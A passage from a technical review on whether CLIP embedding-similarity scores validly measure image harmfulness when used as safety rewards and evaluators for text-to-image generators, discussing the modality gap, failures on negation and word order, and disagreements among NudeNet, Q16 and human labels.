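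| (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 5 and −1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| (4, 3) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | 5 and −1 | −0.60 | 0.89 |

All three rows give the same predictions, but the two items go from similar to unrelated to opposed. The cosine between the user and item 1 also changes, and that pair is the closer parallel to an image and a text. For models with as many dimensions as items, Steck and colleagues found a permissible D that makes the cosine between any two different items zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and the cosines grouped the items very differently under three reasonable choices of D.

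The freedom disappears if the penalty applies to the user and item embeddings separately. The cosines are then unique, but Steck and colleagues left open whether these values are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They expected deep networks to have similar or larger problems. One remedy they suggested was to train on cosine similarity itself.

CLIP already scales every vector to length 1 before it computes the loss. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) bases its reply to Steck and colleagues on this kind of normalization and names CLIP as a model in which the ambiguity never arises. Bouhsine's general proof has a gap, because it overlooks that stretching some dimensions and shrinking others can leave a vector's length unchanged. CLIP's case doesn't depend on that proof, because its loss is a function of the cosines. A rescaling that changes how an image's cosines compare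 with one another will therefore generally change the loss too. Bouhsine concedes that normalizing after training doesn't fix the problem, so the objection still applies to any encoder trained on raw dot products.

The arbitrariness result therefore does not apply to CLIP's image-text cosines. It is more relevant to cosines between two texts, which are not part of CLIP's loss, so training shapes them only indirectly, through the images that both texts have to match. *SafeDiffusion-R1* uses such a cosine to decide which prompts are unsafe.

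*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that an invertible linear map of an embedding space preserves the information in it but can change the cosines. CLIP's training picks out the one set of cosines that best matches web images to their captions, but this doesn't guarantee that those cosines also track harmfulness.

### Why matched pairs score so far below 1

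Matched image-caption pairs in CLIP have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to 0.4. They would score 1 if each image and its caption had the same embedding. The scores are lower because of the modality gap, meaning that image embeddings occupy one region of the joint embedding space and text embeddings another. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, measured this gap in a CLIP model that they had trained further on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The average image vector and the average text vector were 0.88 apart, and a linear classifier could tell image vectors from text vectors 99.98 percent of the time.

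CLIP's loss permits such a gap, as a short calculation shows. Take image vectors u and text vectors v of length 1, choose a number g between 0 and 1, and give every vector one extra dimension:

$$u'=\big(\sqrt{1-g}\,u,\ \sqrt{g}\big),\qquad v'=\big(\sqrt{1-g}\,v,\ -\sqrt{g}\big)$$

The new vectors still have length 1, and their cosine is

$$\cos(u',v')=(1-g)\cos(u,v)-g$$

If the temperature is also multiplied by 1 − g, every cosine divided by the temperature drops by the same constant. That constant cancels in the fraction inside the loss, so the loss doesn't change. With g = 0.35, a perfect match goes from a cosine of 1 to 0.30. CLIP learns its temperature, so until 1/τ reaches its cap, the loss doesn't favor the version in which perfect matches score 1.

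This explains why a gap can persist but not why one forms, and researchers have proposed several causes. One is that two encoders with different random starting weights begin in separate narrow cones, and training never brings the cones together. Another is that some web images are paired with the wrong captions. A third is an imbalance of information, because a photograph contains far more than its caption mentions. Mager and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the loss. They removed the other three causes by giving two encoders identical starting weights and training them on differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. A gap of 0.75 still formed at a temperature of 0.01, the value that CLIP reaches in training, compared with 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09.

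Their explanation concerns pairs that the model can't rank correctly. At low temperatures the loss for such a pair is roughly

$$\frac{\max_j s_{ij}-s_{ii}}{\tau}$$

which is the margin of the mistake divided by a very small number. Training can reduce this without correcting the order, by squeezing all the similarities towards their mean. The texts then form a tight cluster some distance from the image. The experiment used a very small network and tiny grey images, so it shows that the loss can produce a gap by itself, while the other causes may still add to the gap in CLIP.

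In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) broke the embeddings of CLIP and similar models into sparse features. Some were active only for images or only for texts. These features accounted for the whole gap, and removing them closed it without harming performance. The features active for both kinds of input carried all of the agreement between images and texts. These findings fit with Mager and colleagues' account, which describes how the gap arises.

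### What cancels in a ranking and what doesn't

*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) explains why the gap does little harm to search. A search succeeds if the right item scores higher than every other item. If the gap adds the same constant to every image's cosine with a text, the images' order and the differences between their scores stay the same. The constant also has no effect under Group Relative Policy Optimization, which divides by the standard deviation and so removes the compression by 1 − g as well. The modality gap alone is therefore no reason to avoid using a cosine as a training reward for images made from one prompt.

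A fixed threshold, unlike a ranking, depends on the size of the gap. If a platform blocks images whose cosine with "a bloody injury" exceeds 0.25, a different CLIP model with a wider gap might score the same images 0.05 lower, so most of them would pass even if the model ranks them identically. The driving reward in *VLM-RL* subtracts one cosine from another, which removes a constant offset but not the compression, so its clipping range has to suit the encoder.

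Some offsets differ from image to image, so they don't cancel in a ranking. *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) studied these offsets with Winoground, a benchmark of 400 cases, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in different arrangements. The smaller CLIP model tested picked the right caption for both images in 31 percent of cases, but the right image for both captions in only 11.25 percent. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time on either task. A reward for an image generator has to do the harder task, choosing between images for a fixed text.

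To find the cause, Anudeep and Poddar split each image's two scores into a shared part and a contrast:

$$a_i=\tfrac12(s_{i0}+s_{i1}),\qquad b_i=\tfrac12(s_{i0}-s_{i1})$$

Here $a_i$ measures how close image i lies to what the two captions have in common, and $b_i$ measures how strongly it favours caption 0 over caption 1. Image 0 belongs with caption 0. Both captions select the right image only if

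$$b_0-b_1>|a_0-a_1|$$

In 60 percent of the failures, the contrast between the captions favored the correct match, but the images differed more in how close they were to the captions' shared subject. The image closer to that subject therefore scored higher with both captions.

This is an argument for rewards built from two opposed texts. With equal weights, *VLM-RL*'s difference between a positive and a negative cosine is exactly $b_i$, and the shared part cancels. On Winoground, $b_i$ ranked the two images correctly in 64.5 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The best of the five models, from the later SigLIP family, reached 70 percent. But the texts have to form a close pair. When Anudeep and Poddar removed the shared direction of an unrelated pair of captions, or a direction built from the caption's nouns, results got slightly worse. By analogy, a safety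 direction should come from texts that differ in the harmful attribute and as little else as possible.

### Anchors that contain "no"

CLIP handles negation badly, though adding a negation is the obvious way to write such a pair, as in "a street with weapons" and "a street with no weapons". Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built NegBench, a benchmark with 79,000 examples drawn from photographs, videos and medical images. For each picture, they listed objects it contained and had a language model propose absent objects that often accompany them. Where a dataset had no object labels, they used an object detector to check that the proposed objects were absent.

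In the multiple-choice part, a model has to pick the correct description of a picture from four. The options affirm an object, deny one, or do both, as in "This image includes A but not B." A language model reworded the sentences so they wouldn't all follow one template. Among the standard CLIP-type models compared, the original CLIP had the best result, 39 percent on COCO photographs, against 25 percent for guessing. Models with up to seven times as many parameters did no better, and neither did newer designs such as SigLIP.

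On another photograph collection, CLIP got 82 percent right when the correct answer said an object was present and 3 percent when it said one was absent. Random guessing would score far higher than 3 percent. CLIP tended to choose sentences that said a visible object was absent. For a picture of a dog, "This image does not include a dog" scored well because it mentions a dog. Alhamoud and colleagues also compared 24 affirmative and 24 negated phrasings for each object and found that the CLIP embeddings of the two groups overlapped.

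CLIP-style models probably fail to handle negation because captions usually mention what is in a picture. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7 percent of the captions in CLIP-style training data contain a negation. With so few examples, a model can match captions to images well while ignoring the word "no".

A reward for similarity to "no weapons" is therefore likely to favour pictures of weapons. This is an inference, because NegBench didn't test rewards or harmful content, but the mechanism doesn't depend on which noun is negated. A safety direction from "weapons" to "no weapons" is the difference between their embeddings, scaled to length 1. If the two embeddings almost coincide, that difference is small and may mostly reflect incidental features of the wording, which the scaling magnifies. *VLM-RL* has a mild case of this problem.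 Its positive text, "the road is clear with no car accidents", mentions the accidents it rules out, which could pull its embedding towards that of the collision sentence it is meant to oppose.

The simplest fix is to move the negation from the text to the formula, subtracting similarity to "weapons" instead of adding similarity to "no weapons". The LORD driving reward did this with a text describing what to avoid. Xiao and colleagues automate the idea for search with CLIPGlasses, an add-on that leaves CLIP unchanged. It estimates the embedding of the concept a sentence negates and subtracts a weighted similarity to it. CLIPGlasses scored 96.56 percent on the kind of negated captions it had trained on, but only 34.51 percent on a COCO multiple-choice test built by other researchers. That was ahead of a rival's 25.70 percent but not far above guessing.

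Fine-tuning on negated captions helps more. Alhamoud and colleagues generated about 70 million of them and used them to raise CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy on COCO from 39.2 to 54.4 percent. Training on the same images with ordinary captions lowered it to 34.7 percent, so the gain came from the negations. The improved model still gets almost half the questions wrong, which is too unreliable for a safety rule.

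Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found that the information is already present inside CLIP. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions and trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions, using the internal states of CLIP's text encoder. At the fourth layer it was right at least 99 percent of the time. The classifier's weights give a direction W of length 1, and the method shifts the state h at every layer towards it:

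$$h\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,W,\qquad \alpha=0.13$$

Steering happens while CLIP encodes a query and requires no retraining. Sammani and colleagues tested it on 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, and had a larger vision-language model judge the retrieved images. The share of queries whose top image was correct rose from 44.9 to 54.3 percent. Alhamoud and colleagues' fine-tuned model reached 53.1 percent, but it scored slightly higher than steering when either of two smaller models judged the images, so the two methods perform about equally on this measure.

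There were only ten queries for unusual scenes, such as a book not made of paper. Steering found a correct image first for eight of them, plain CLIP for six and the fine-tuned model for five. The classifier may have learned to spot words such as "no" and "without", which doesn't show that the encoder represents which object is missing. The retrieval gains suggest that the encoder does represent this to some extent.

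Sammani and colleagues also give a reason not to overstate the problem. According to their largest judge, plain CLIP's top image fitted the scene for 47.2 percent of NegBench's search queries, and both fitted the scene and lacked the excluded object for 40.3 percent. About 85 percent of the images that fitted the scene therefore also lacked the excluded object. Most photographs of a kitchen contain no handbag, so a search engine can return a correct image even if it ignores the negation. A safety reward can't rely on this when a user has asked the generator for a weapon, because the image will probably contain one.

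### Who does what to whom

Many harms depend on who does what to whom. "A dog biting a child" and "a child biting a dog" contain the same words, but only the first describes an emergency. *VALSE* (2021), an early benchmark for models that combine images and language, included captions with the roles swapped, such as a woman shouting at a man instead of a man shouting at a woman. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) reports that CLIPScore, which grades captions using the plain cosine, can be insensitive to shuffled words.

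In recent tests, CLIP also did little or no better than guessing at matching attributes to objects. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, had CLIP choose between a correct caption for a computer-generated scene of two objects and one with the attributes swapped, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle". It was right 56, 51 and 50 percent of the time on three datasets, where guessing gives 50. CLIP also did poorly on relations. In the 233 Winoground cases that Anudeep and Poddar list as relation swaps, it chose the right caption for both images 22.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than guessing would. In one of the cases it got wrong, the captions differ in who is kissing whom.

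The embeddings do contain information about attributes. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the image vectors alone, the classifiers identified the colour of a given object with 96 percent accuracy on the simplest dataset. Classifiers trained on the text vectors reached 100 percent. The two encoders store this information in different directions, so the cosine similarity between image and text vectors doesn't capture it. Multiplying the text vectors by one learned matrix, with both encoders frozen, raised accuracy on that dataset from 58 to 95 percent. On real photographs, the same approach raised accuracy on a test of relations from 63 to 82 percent. The modified version was slightly worse at recognizing single objects.

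For a safety reward, this means premise 2 is the one that fails. The score can fail to rise with the right concept even when the anchor text expresses it and the image embedding contains it. This is also a practical case of what *Gauge Freedom* describes, since a linear map that adds no information about the picture turned an almost useless cosine into a good one. The claim that CLIP is blind to roles could refer to the embeddings or to the cosine, which is what the rewards use.

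How much insensitivity to word order matters depends on the construct. An anchor that describes nudity names something visible and involves no roles, so word order hardly affects it. A general anchor for violence may also work, because a fight is violent whoever started it. But if a reward treats a sentence as a list of words, it can't enforce a rule about who may do what to whom, because the same people and objects can appear in both harmful and harmless scenes. Images of an officer striking a protester and of a protester striking an officer would get nearly the same score against either description. Images of a carer lifting a patient and of a carer pinning one down might too, if the verb contributes too little to the score.

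### What happens when the wording changes

If an anchor text stands for a concept, another phrase for the same concept should give a similar score. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh et al., 2024) gives an example where it doesn't. For one picture of brown grass, CLIP's cosine similarity was 0.236 with "brown grass", 0.240 with "blue grass" and 0.249 with "chestnut grass". Changing "brown" to a synonym moved the score by 0.013, more than three times as much as changing it to the wrong colour.

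They tested this on 56,191 images, each with an original caption, a wrong caption and a second correct one made by substituting a synonym or reordering phrases. A model passes if both correct captions score higher than the wrong one. Adding the second correct caption lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.9 percent according to the paper's abstract and 14.9 percent according to its introduction, while people scored 99 percent. Some decline is built into the test, since random scores would pass half the time with one correct caption and a third of the time with two. But accuracy fell by up to 38.7 percent in models that other researchers had fine-tuned to reject wrong captions, because those models had learned to treat any change to a caption as an error. In the grass example, one of them correctly scored "brown" above "blue" but scored "chestnut" below both. Fine-tuning CLIP to be more sensitive to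 roles can therefore also make a reward depend more on which synonym the designer chooses.

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that swapping the first two sentences of a long caption generally makes retrieval worse, more so for SigLIP models than for CLIP. A longer, more exact anchor, such as a paragraph that carefully defines harmful content, might therefore give different scores depending on which sentence comes first.

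None of these studies measured how rewording affects the training of a generator. A change that is the same for every image would cancel, so what matters is whether it differs between images. Write t and t′ for the embeddings of two wordings, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ for two images. Switching from t to t′ changes the difference between the images' scores by

$$(z_1-z_2)\cdot(t'-t)$$

Suppose the two wordings have a cosine of 0.95 with each other and the two images a cosine of 0.90. In the formula, the difference between the wordings then has a length of about 0.32 and the difference between the images about 0.45, so the change can't exceed about 0.14. It will usually be much smaller. If the two differences point in unrelated directions in a space of 512 dimensions, a typical change is about 0.006. That is almost half of the 0.013 gap between the best and worst images in the earlier example of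 four images from one prompt, and enough to reverse the order of images with close scores.

Averaging several anchors, as *SafeDiffusion-R1* does, should cancel some of the effects of how each anchor is worded, but not the effects that the anchors share. Before training, designers can check how much wording still matters by scoring the same groups of images with several sets of synonymous anchors and counting how often the images' order changes.

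## Whether the score agrees with other measures of harm

If an embedding-similarity reward measures harmfulness, it should agree with independent measures of harmfulness (premise 3). SafeDiffusion-R1 (Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) is a good case for checking this because it uses a reward designed to capture safety and two separate detectors to grade the results. Kumar and colleagues trained a generator to earn more reward, then measured how much harmful content the detectors still found. This evidence is indirect because they didn't compare the reward with the detectors' results image by image.

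### Training and evaluating SafeDiffusion-R1

The generator is Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used open model. The training data contain only prompts. The main training set has about 1,900 prompts for nudity, written by the chatbot Grok, and more than 7,100 harmless prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. If a prompt tests as unsafe, the reward shifts the prompt's embedding along the safety direction before comparing it with the generated image.

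The unsafe anchor texts mention only pornography, but two of the safe ones also exclude violence: "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". CLIP tends to ignore negation, so these two may shift the safe average towards the content they exclude.

Using more anchors doesn't necessarily define safety better. In another run, Kumar and colleagues used a larger and more varied set of anchors written by ChatGPT. They tested the generator on GenEval, which measures whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions. It scored 10.8 percent, compared with 42.08 percent for the untrained generator and 47.83 percent for the main model.

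The safety evaluation used I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, counted those it found with a confidence of at least 0.6. Q16, which classifies images only as inappropriate or not, gave the share of images it flagged in each of seven groups of prompts. A rate of 17 percent for violence therefore means that Q16 flagged 17 percent of the images made from violence prompts, whether or not they showed violence.

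### Two detectors, two rankings

Kumar and colleagues trained a main model and an "unsafe anchor" variant that has no safe anchors. The table splits NudeNet's detections into two groups of body parts and gives four of the Q16 rates.

| Measure | Before training | Main model | Unsafe-anchor variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, all detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| NudeNet, breasts, genitals and buttocks | 304 | 4 | 3 |
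| NudeNet, feet, bellies and armpits | 342 | 27 | 12 |
| Q16, all prompts | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| Q16, sexual prompts | 60.2% | 11.60% | 27.18% |
| Q16, violence prompts | 46.3% | 17.33% | 32.01% |
| Q16, harassment prompts | 37.5% | 25.12% | 39.56% |

NudeNet and Q16 give different answers about which model is safer. The unsafe-anchor variant had 15 NudeNet detections, compared with 31 for the main model, but its overall inappropriate rate under Q16 was 33.43 percent, compared with 18.07 percent. The paper's abstract reports 15 detections and a rate of 18.07 percent as results of one method, but no single model achieved both.

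The conflict is smaller than it looks from the totals, because feet, bellies and armpits account for 15 of the 16 detections that separate the models. The counts for body parts that most people would call nudity are 4 and 3, which is no real difference. The Q16 gap is more substantial. The variant's rate is almost twice the main model's, and for harassment prompts it is slightly above the untrained generator's.

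The 99 percent cut in detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks is fairly strong evidence that the reward works for nudity, since a score unrelated to nudity would be very unlikely to produce it. Kumar and colleagues also compared results with and without steering on 2,258 prompts. The average unsafe score from NudeNet fell almost to zero with steering, but stayed above 0.6 throughout training without it. NudeNet may not be a fully independent measure, though. The researchers chose the steering strength by its effect on the nudity rate in a validation set, and if they measured that rate with NudeNet, they had already used NudeNet to design the reward.

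### Low unsafe scores from ruined images

A generator can also avoid nudity by no longer drawing anything recognizable. Kumar and colleagues compared several rewards using three measures. The unsafe score comes from NudeNet's results on nudity prompts. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. Prompt match is measured by CLIP similarity, and higher is better.

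| Reward | Unsafe score | FID | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 0.99 | 90.91 | 27.07 |
| SafeCLIP | 0.246 | 99.59 | 28.76 |
| SafeCLIP with LLaVA penalty | 0.151 | 103.40 | 28.44 |
| Negative-only CLIP | 0.018 | 167.49 | 23.31 |
| Steering reward | 0.002 | 98.52 | 28.74 |

The SafeCLIP reward is higher for images that match harmless prompts and lower for images that match nudity prompts. The LLaVA version subtracts a further fixed amount whenever a vision-language model classifies an image as fitting a harmful description. The negative-only reward is the negative of the image's CLIP similarity to a nudity prompt.

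Under the negative-only reward, the generator collapsed and made blurred, structureless images that matched no prompt, as the FID of 167 shows. Its unsafe score of 0.018 alone would suggest near-complete success. NudeNet was correct, because a blur contains no nudity. The reward and the detector agreed even though the generator had not learned to draw a clothed person.

Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that this is a general weakness of safety evaluations. They found that NudeNet and Q16 often class the noise from a collapsed generator as safe. Their own evaluation uses a vision-language model to sort images into four classes: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, and not relevant to the prompt. The fourth class keeps ruined images from counting as successes.

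The steering reward reached the lowest unsafe score without causing a collapse, and its FID was only slightly worse than the base model's. Comparing it with the negative-only reward doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the negative-only run also trained without harmless prompts, which may explain part of the damage.

### A plot that had to rise

Kumar and colleagues also offer a plot as validation of steering. It shows how a prompt's "safety score", the product of its embedding z and the safety direction v, changes as the steering strength α increases. The score rises for both safe and unsafe prompts, whether they use synonyms, a few keywords or negations. It had to rise, because steering adds αv to the embedding and the score measures how far the embedding points along v.

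Both vectors have length 1. Write c for the score before steering, z·v. If nobody rescales the steered embedding, its score is

$$(z+\alpha v)\cdot v=c+\alpha$$

which rises by exactly α. If the steered embedding is rescaled to length 1, as in the reward, the score and its slope are

$$s(\alpha)=\frac{c+\alpha}{\sqrt{1+2\alpha c+\alpha^2}},\qquad \frac{ds}{d\alpha}=\frac{1-c^2}{(1+2\alpha c+\alpha^2)^{3/2}}$$

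Since c lies between −1 and 1, the slope is positive unless z points exactly along or against v. The derivation uses only v's length, so a direction from "cat" to "dog", or one made of random numbers, would also produce a rising curve.

Kumar and colleagues also stress that the score gap between safe and unsafe prompts stays stable as α grows. Without rescaling, this stability is also automatic, because every score rises by the same amount. With rescaling, the gap depends only on the starting scores and α. For two prompts that start at 0.10 and −0.20, the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22 at α = 0.5 and to 0.11 at α = 1.

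Such a plot is informative only at its left edge, where α is zero. If safe prompts already score higher than unsafe ones there, the direction separates safe text from unsafe text. But the reward has to rank images, and the plot doesn't show whether it can because it includes only text.

### Q16 is another CLIP cosine

Q16 is named after a question in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, about whether any of the data might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it to help people find such images in large collections. They left CLIP unchanged and started with two sentences, one describing an image as about something positive and the other as about something negative. They then adjusted the embeddings of the two sentences until their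 cosines with the image embeddings sorted a set of human-rated images correctly.

Write $q_{\text{neg}}$ and $q_{\text{pos}}$ for the adjusted embeddings, scaled to length 1. Q16 flags an image with embedding z if its cosine with the negative text is the higher one, which means

$$z\cdot(q_{\text{neg}}-q_{\text{pos}})>0$$

Q16 places an image along the difference between two text vectors, as a safety direction does. The two methods differ mainly in that human ratings determined Q16's texts, while a designer wrote the reward's anchors.

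The ratings came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 images with clearly negative average ratings and the 712 with clearly positive ones, and Q16 classified 96.3 percent of these correctly in cross-validation. They left out the 1,267 neutral images, 43 percent of the database, so the accuracy applies only to clear cases, and images made from the same prompt will seldom differ that clearly.

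Q16 also flags more than harmful images. It flagged 40,501 of the roughly 1.3 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a standard dataset. The most common labels among them were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but they also included 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders. Schramowski and colleagues warned that Q16 may mainly reflect the moral views of the people who rated the pictures, and they advised dataset creators to inspect flagged images instead of deleting them.

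Agreement between Q16 and SafeDiffusion-R1's reward may therefore be partly method variance. The reward uses a different encoder, HPSv2, which is based on a larger CLIP model, so a direction in one embedding space can't be copied to the other. But both encoders learned to match web images to captions. If that training makes both treat a painted nude as harmless, the reward and Q16 will agree and both will be wrong. Their agreement is still some evidence that the reward measures harmfulness, because Q16 contains information from thousands of human raters that the reward never had.

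This matters most for the paper's claim that safety generalized to kinds of harm the model was not trained on. Kumar and colleagues trained the main model on nudity prompts, yet Q16's rate also fell by more than half for hate, violence, self-harm and shocking prompts. But both scores may respond to a general contrast between wholesome and disturbing pictures, and training may have moved images towards the wholesome end without reliably removing weapons or wounds. NudeNet results can't distinguish between these explanations because NudeNet detects only body parts. Human labels for violence could distinguish between them, but the evaluation doesn't include any.

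### Training on one measure and grading with another

One way to check for method variance is to grade a trained system with a measure that was not used in its training. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained a model to rewrite risky prompts, using a reward that combines the generated image's Q16 score with its CLIP similarity to the original prompt. They compared the model with POSI, an earlier prompt rewriter whose reward also included Q16.

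They graded the images in two ways. The first counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The second used a multi-headed safety classifier that they had not used in training. The table gives the share of inappropriate images.

| Method | Q16 or NudeNet | Held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| POSI | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| New method, one rewrite | 0.18 | 0.14 |
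| New method, up to three rewrites | 0.13 | 0.11 |

With one rewrite, the new method beats POSI by a quarter on the measure that includes Q16, but not on the held-out classifier. For sexual prompts, the new method scores 0.22 against POSI's 0.26 with Q16 and NudeNet, but 0.27 against POSI's 0.19 with the held-out classifier, which reverses their order. Each of the six groups had only 50 prompts, so a difference of 0.01 means little. Both rewriters still cut the held-out rate by almost half, which suggests that much of the improvement is real, although Q16 seems to exaggerate the new method's lead. The held-out classifier also uses CLIP, so a measure that doesn't might show an even smaller improvement.

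*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its reward from NudeNet and OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial classifier of harmful content, and keeps Q16 for the final check. The proposed method stayed ahead under Q16, and the competing methods kept the same order. This is good evidence that Q16 responds to something that detectors built differently also pick up.

*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the strongest agreement. Across a range of models and settings, violence scores from Q16 had a correlation of 0.943 with scores from GPT-4o, a vision-language model. This correlation is between scores for whole sets of images, so the two detectors could still disagree about individual images.

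If a score correlates with another measure of harm across sets of images, that is enough to rank generators, but it doesn't show that the score can rank images made from one prompt, as training requires. Suppose three versions of a generator make 60, 30 and 12 violent images per hundred, and two detectors each miss a different third of the violent images. Both detectors flag 40, 20 and 8 images, so their counts correlate perfectly across the three versions, but they disagree about two-thirds of the violent images.

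### Where NudeNet and people disagree

NudeNet is a useful check on CLIP-based rewards because its developers trained it from scratch, without CLIP, on about 160,000 labelled images. But its counts depend on which body parts a researcher includes. *SHIFT* (2026) counts nine classes, including exposed feet, armpits and bellies. It counts detections rather than images, so one picture of a barefoot person in a cropped shirt can add several to the total.

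A person would say that picture doesn't show nudity. *TEA* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It describes a method for removing nudity from FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator, and displays images that NudeNet still wrongly counted as failures afterwards. The same images were then rated by LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained for safety assessment, which doesn't treat bare skin on a clothed person as a violation. On two sets of adversarial prompts, LlavaGuard rated well below 1 percent of the modified generator's images unsafe, compared with 11.50 and 20.66 percent of the original generator's.

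Such false alarms could distort a comparison between rewards. If one reward makes the generator draw long sleeves and closed shoes, NudeNet's total falls even if the amount of nudity stays the same. This may be why NudeNet made 15 detections for one version of SafeDiffusion-R1 and 31 for the other.

### CLIP-based classifiers and human labels

The most detailed comparison with human labels is *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers searched a collection of web images and a gallery of AI-generated images with 158 unsafe keywords. Three of them labelled the results using the 11 categories of unsafe images in OpenAI's content policy. After they dropped the images they couldn't judge, 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images remained. Since the safe images also came from unsafe keywords, telling safe from unsafe images in this set is harder than finding harmful images among random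 ones.

The table gives F1 scores for five conventional classifiers, four of which use CLIP. An F1 score combines the share of unsafe images a classifier flags with the share of flagged images that are unsafe, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Category | Classifier | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Q16 | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| Harassment | Q16 | 0.517 | 0.416 |
| Violence | Q16 | 0.693 | 0.612 |
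| Self-harm | Q16 | 0.421 | 0.521 |
| Shocking | Q16 | 0.630 | 0.836 |
| Illegal activity | Q16 | 0.681 | 0.497 |
| Deception | Q16 | 0.762 | 0.384 |
| Political | Q16 | 0.271 | 0.597 |
| Health | Q16 | 0.144 | 0.615 |
| Sexual | Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| Sexual | NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| Sexual | Multi-headed classifier | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Sexual | NudeNet (no CLIP) | 0.650 | 0.596 |

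Q16 agrees well with people on shocking generated images but poorly on hateful ones. Qu and colleagues found that Q16 missed some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols, perhaps because their harm depends on what they stand for and not on how disturbing they look. They did not test Q16 on sexual images because they judged that it doesn't cover them, yet SafeDiffusion-R1 has its lowest Q16 rate, 11.60 percent, on sexual prompts.

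Differences in F1 between categories need careful interpretation, because F1 also depends on how common unsafe images are. In the hate category as a whole, Q16 caught 69 percent of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the safe ones, but its F1 was only 0.533. These figures imply that about 15 percent of the images in the category were hateful, so even a modest false alarm rate produced more false alarms than correct detections.

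Results on generated images were mixed too. Q16 did worse on them in five categories and better in four. Three of the classifiers for sexual images did worse, but the multi-headed classifier, which was trained on generated images, did better. Part of the problem is style. Qu and colleagues used an image generator to turn 17 unsafe photographs that the classifiers had identified correctly into oil paintings, with six strengths of the effect. They also arranged copies in grids. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the painting effect grew stronger or the grid larger, although the content was the same. A generator could therefore lower such a score by changing a picture's style without making its content less harmful.

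The result for Stable Diffusion's filter is the most relevant to embedding-similarity rewards. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) describes the filter as flagging any image that lies close to one of 17 preset concepts in CLIP's embedding space. Qu and colleagues count 20 concepts, including "nude", "sex" and "porn". The filter is therefore close to a plain CLIP similarity with anchor texts. With an overall F1 of 0.785, it agreed with people about sexual images better than any other conventional classifier did. This supports using cosine similarity to measure a narrow construct such as sexual content.

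The same filter does badly as a measure of harm in general. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The filter agreed with their labels on 59.0 percent of the images, not far above the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The multi-headed classifier agreed on 73.5 percent and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2 percent. The filter's anchors are mostly about sex, so it probably failed on other kinds of harm. If so, this is a failure of premise 1 rather than of CLIP's encoder.

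Researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet to cover more kinds of harm, counting an image as unsafe if either flags it. Qu and colleagues calculated an F1 of 0.665 for this combination on the categories it covers. Many published safety results for image generators, including those of Jeon and colleagues, depend on this combination. That error rate could easily exceed the difference between two competing methods.

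### The lack of a settled criterion

When NudeNet and Q16 rank two models differently, deciding which detector is right requires an accepted criterion, and AI safety has hardly any. Desai and colleagues met the same problem with language models. Researchers normally test convergent validity by comparing a new test with one they have already validated, but few, if any, AI benchmarks have been validated.

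They therefore ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concern safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. After excluding eight with uninformative or unreliable scores, they measured how strongly the remaining benchmarks' rankings of the models correlated. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, correlated consistently. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content and avoiding bias often had near-zero or negative correlations with others for the same concept.

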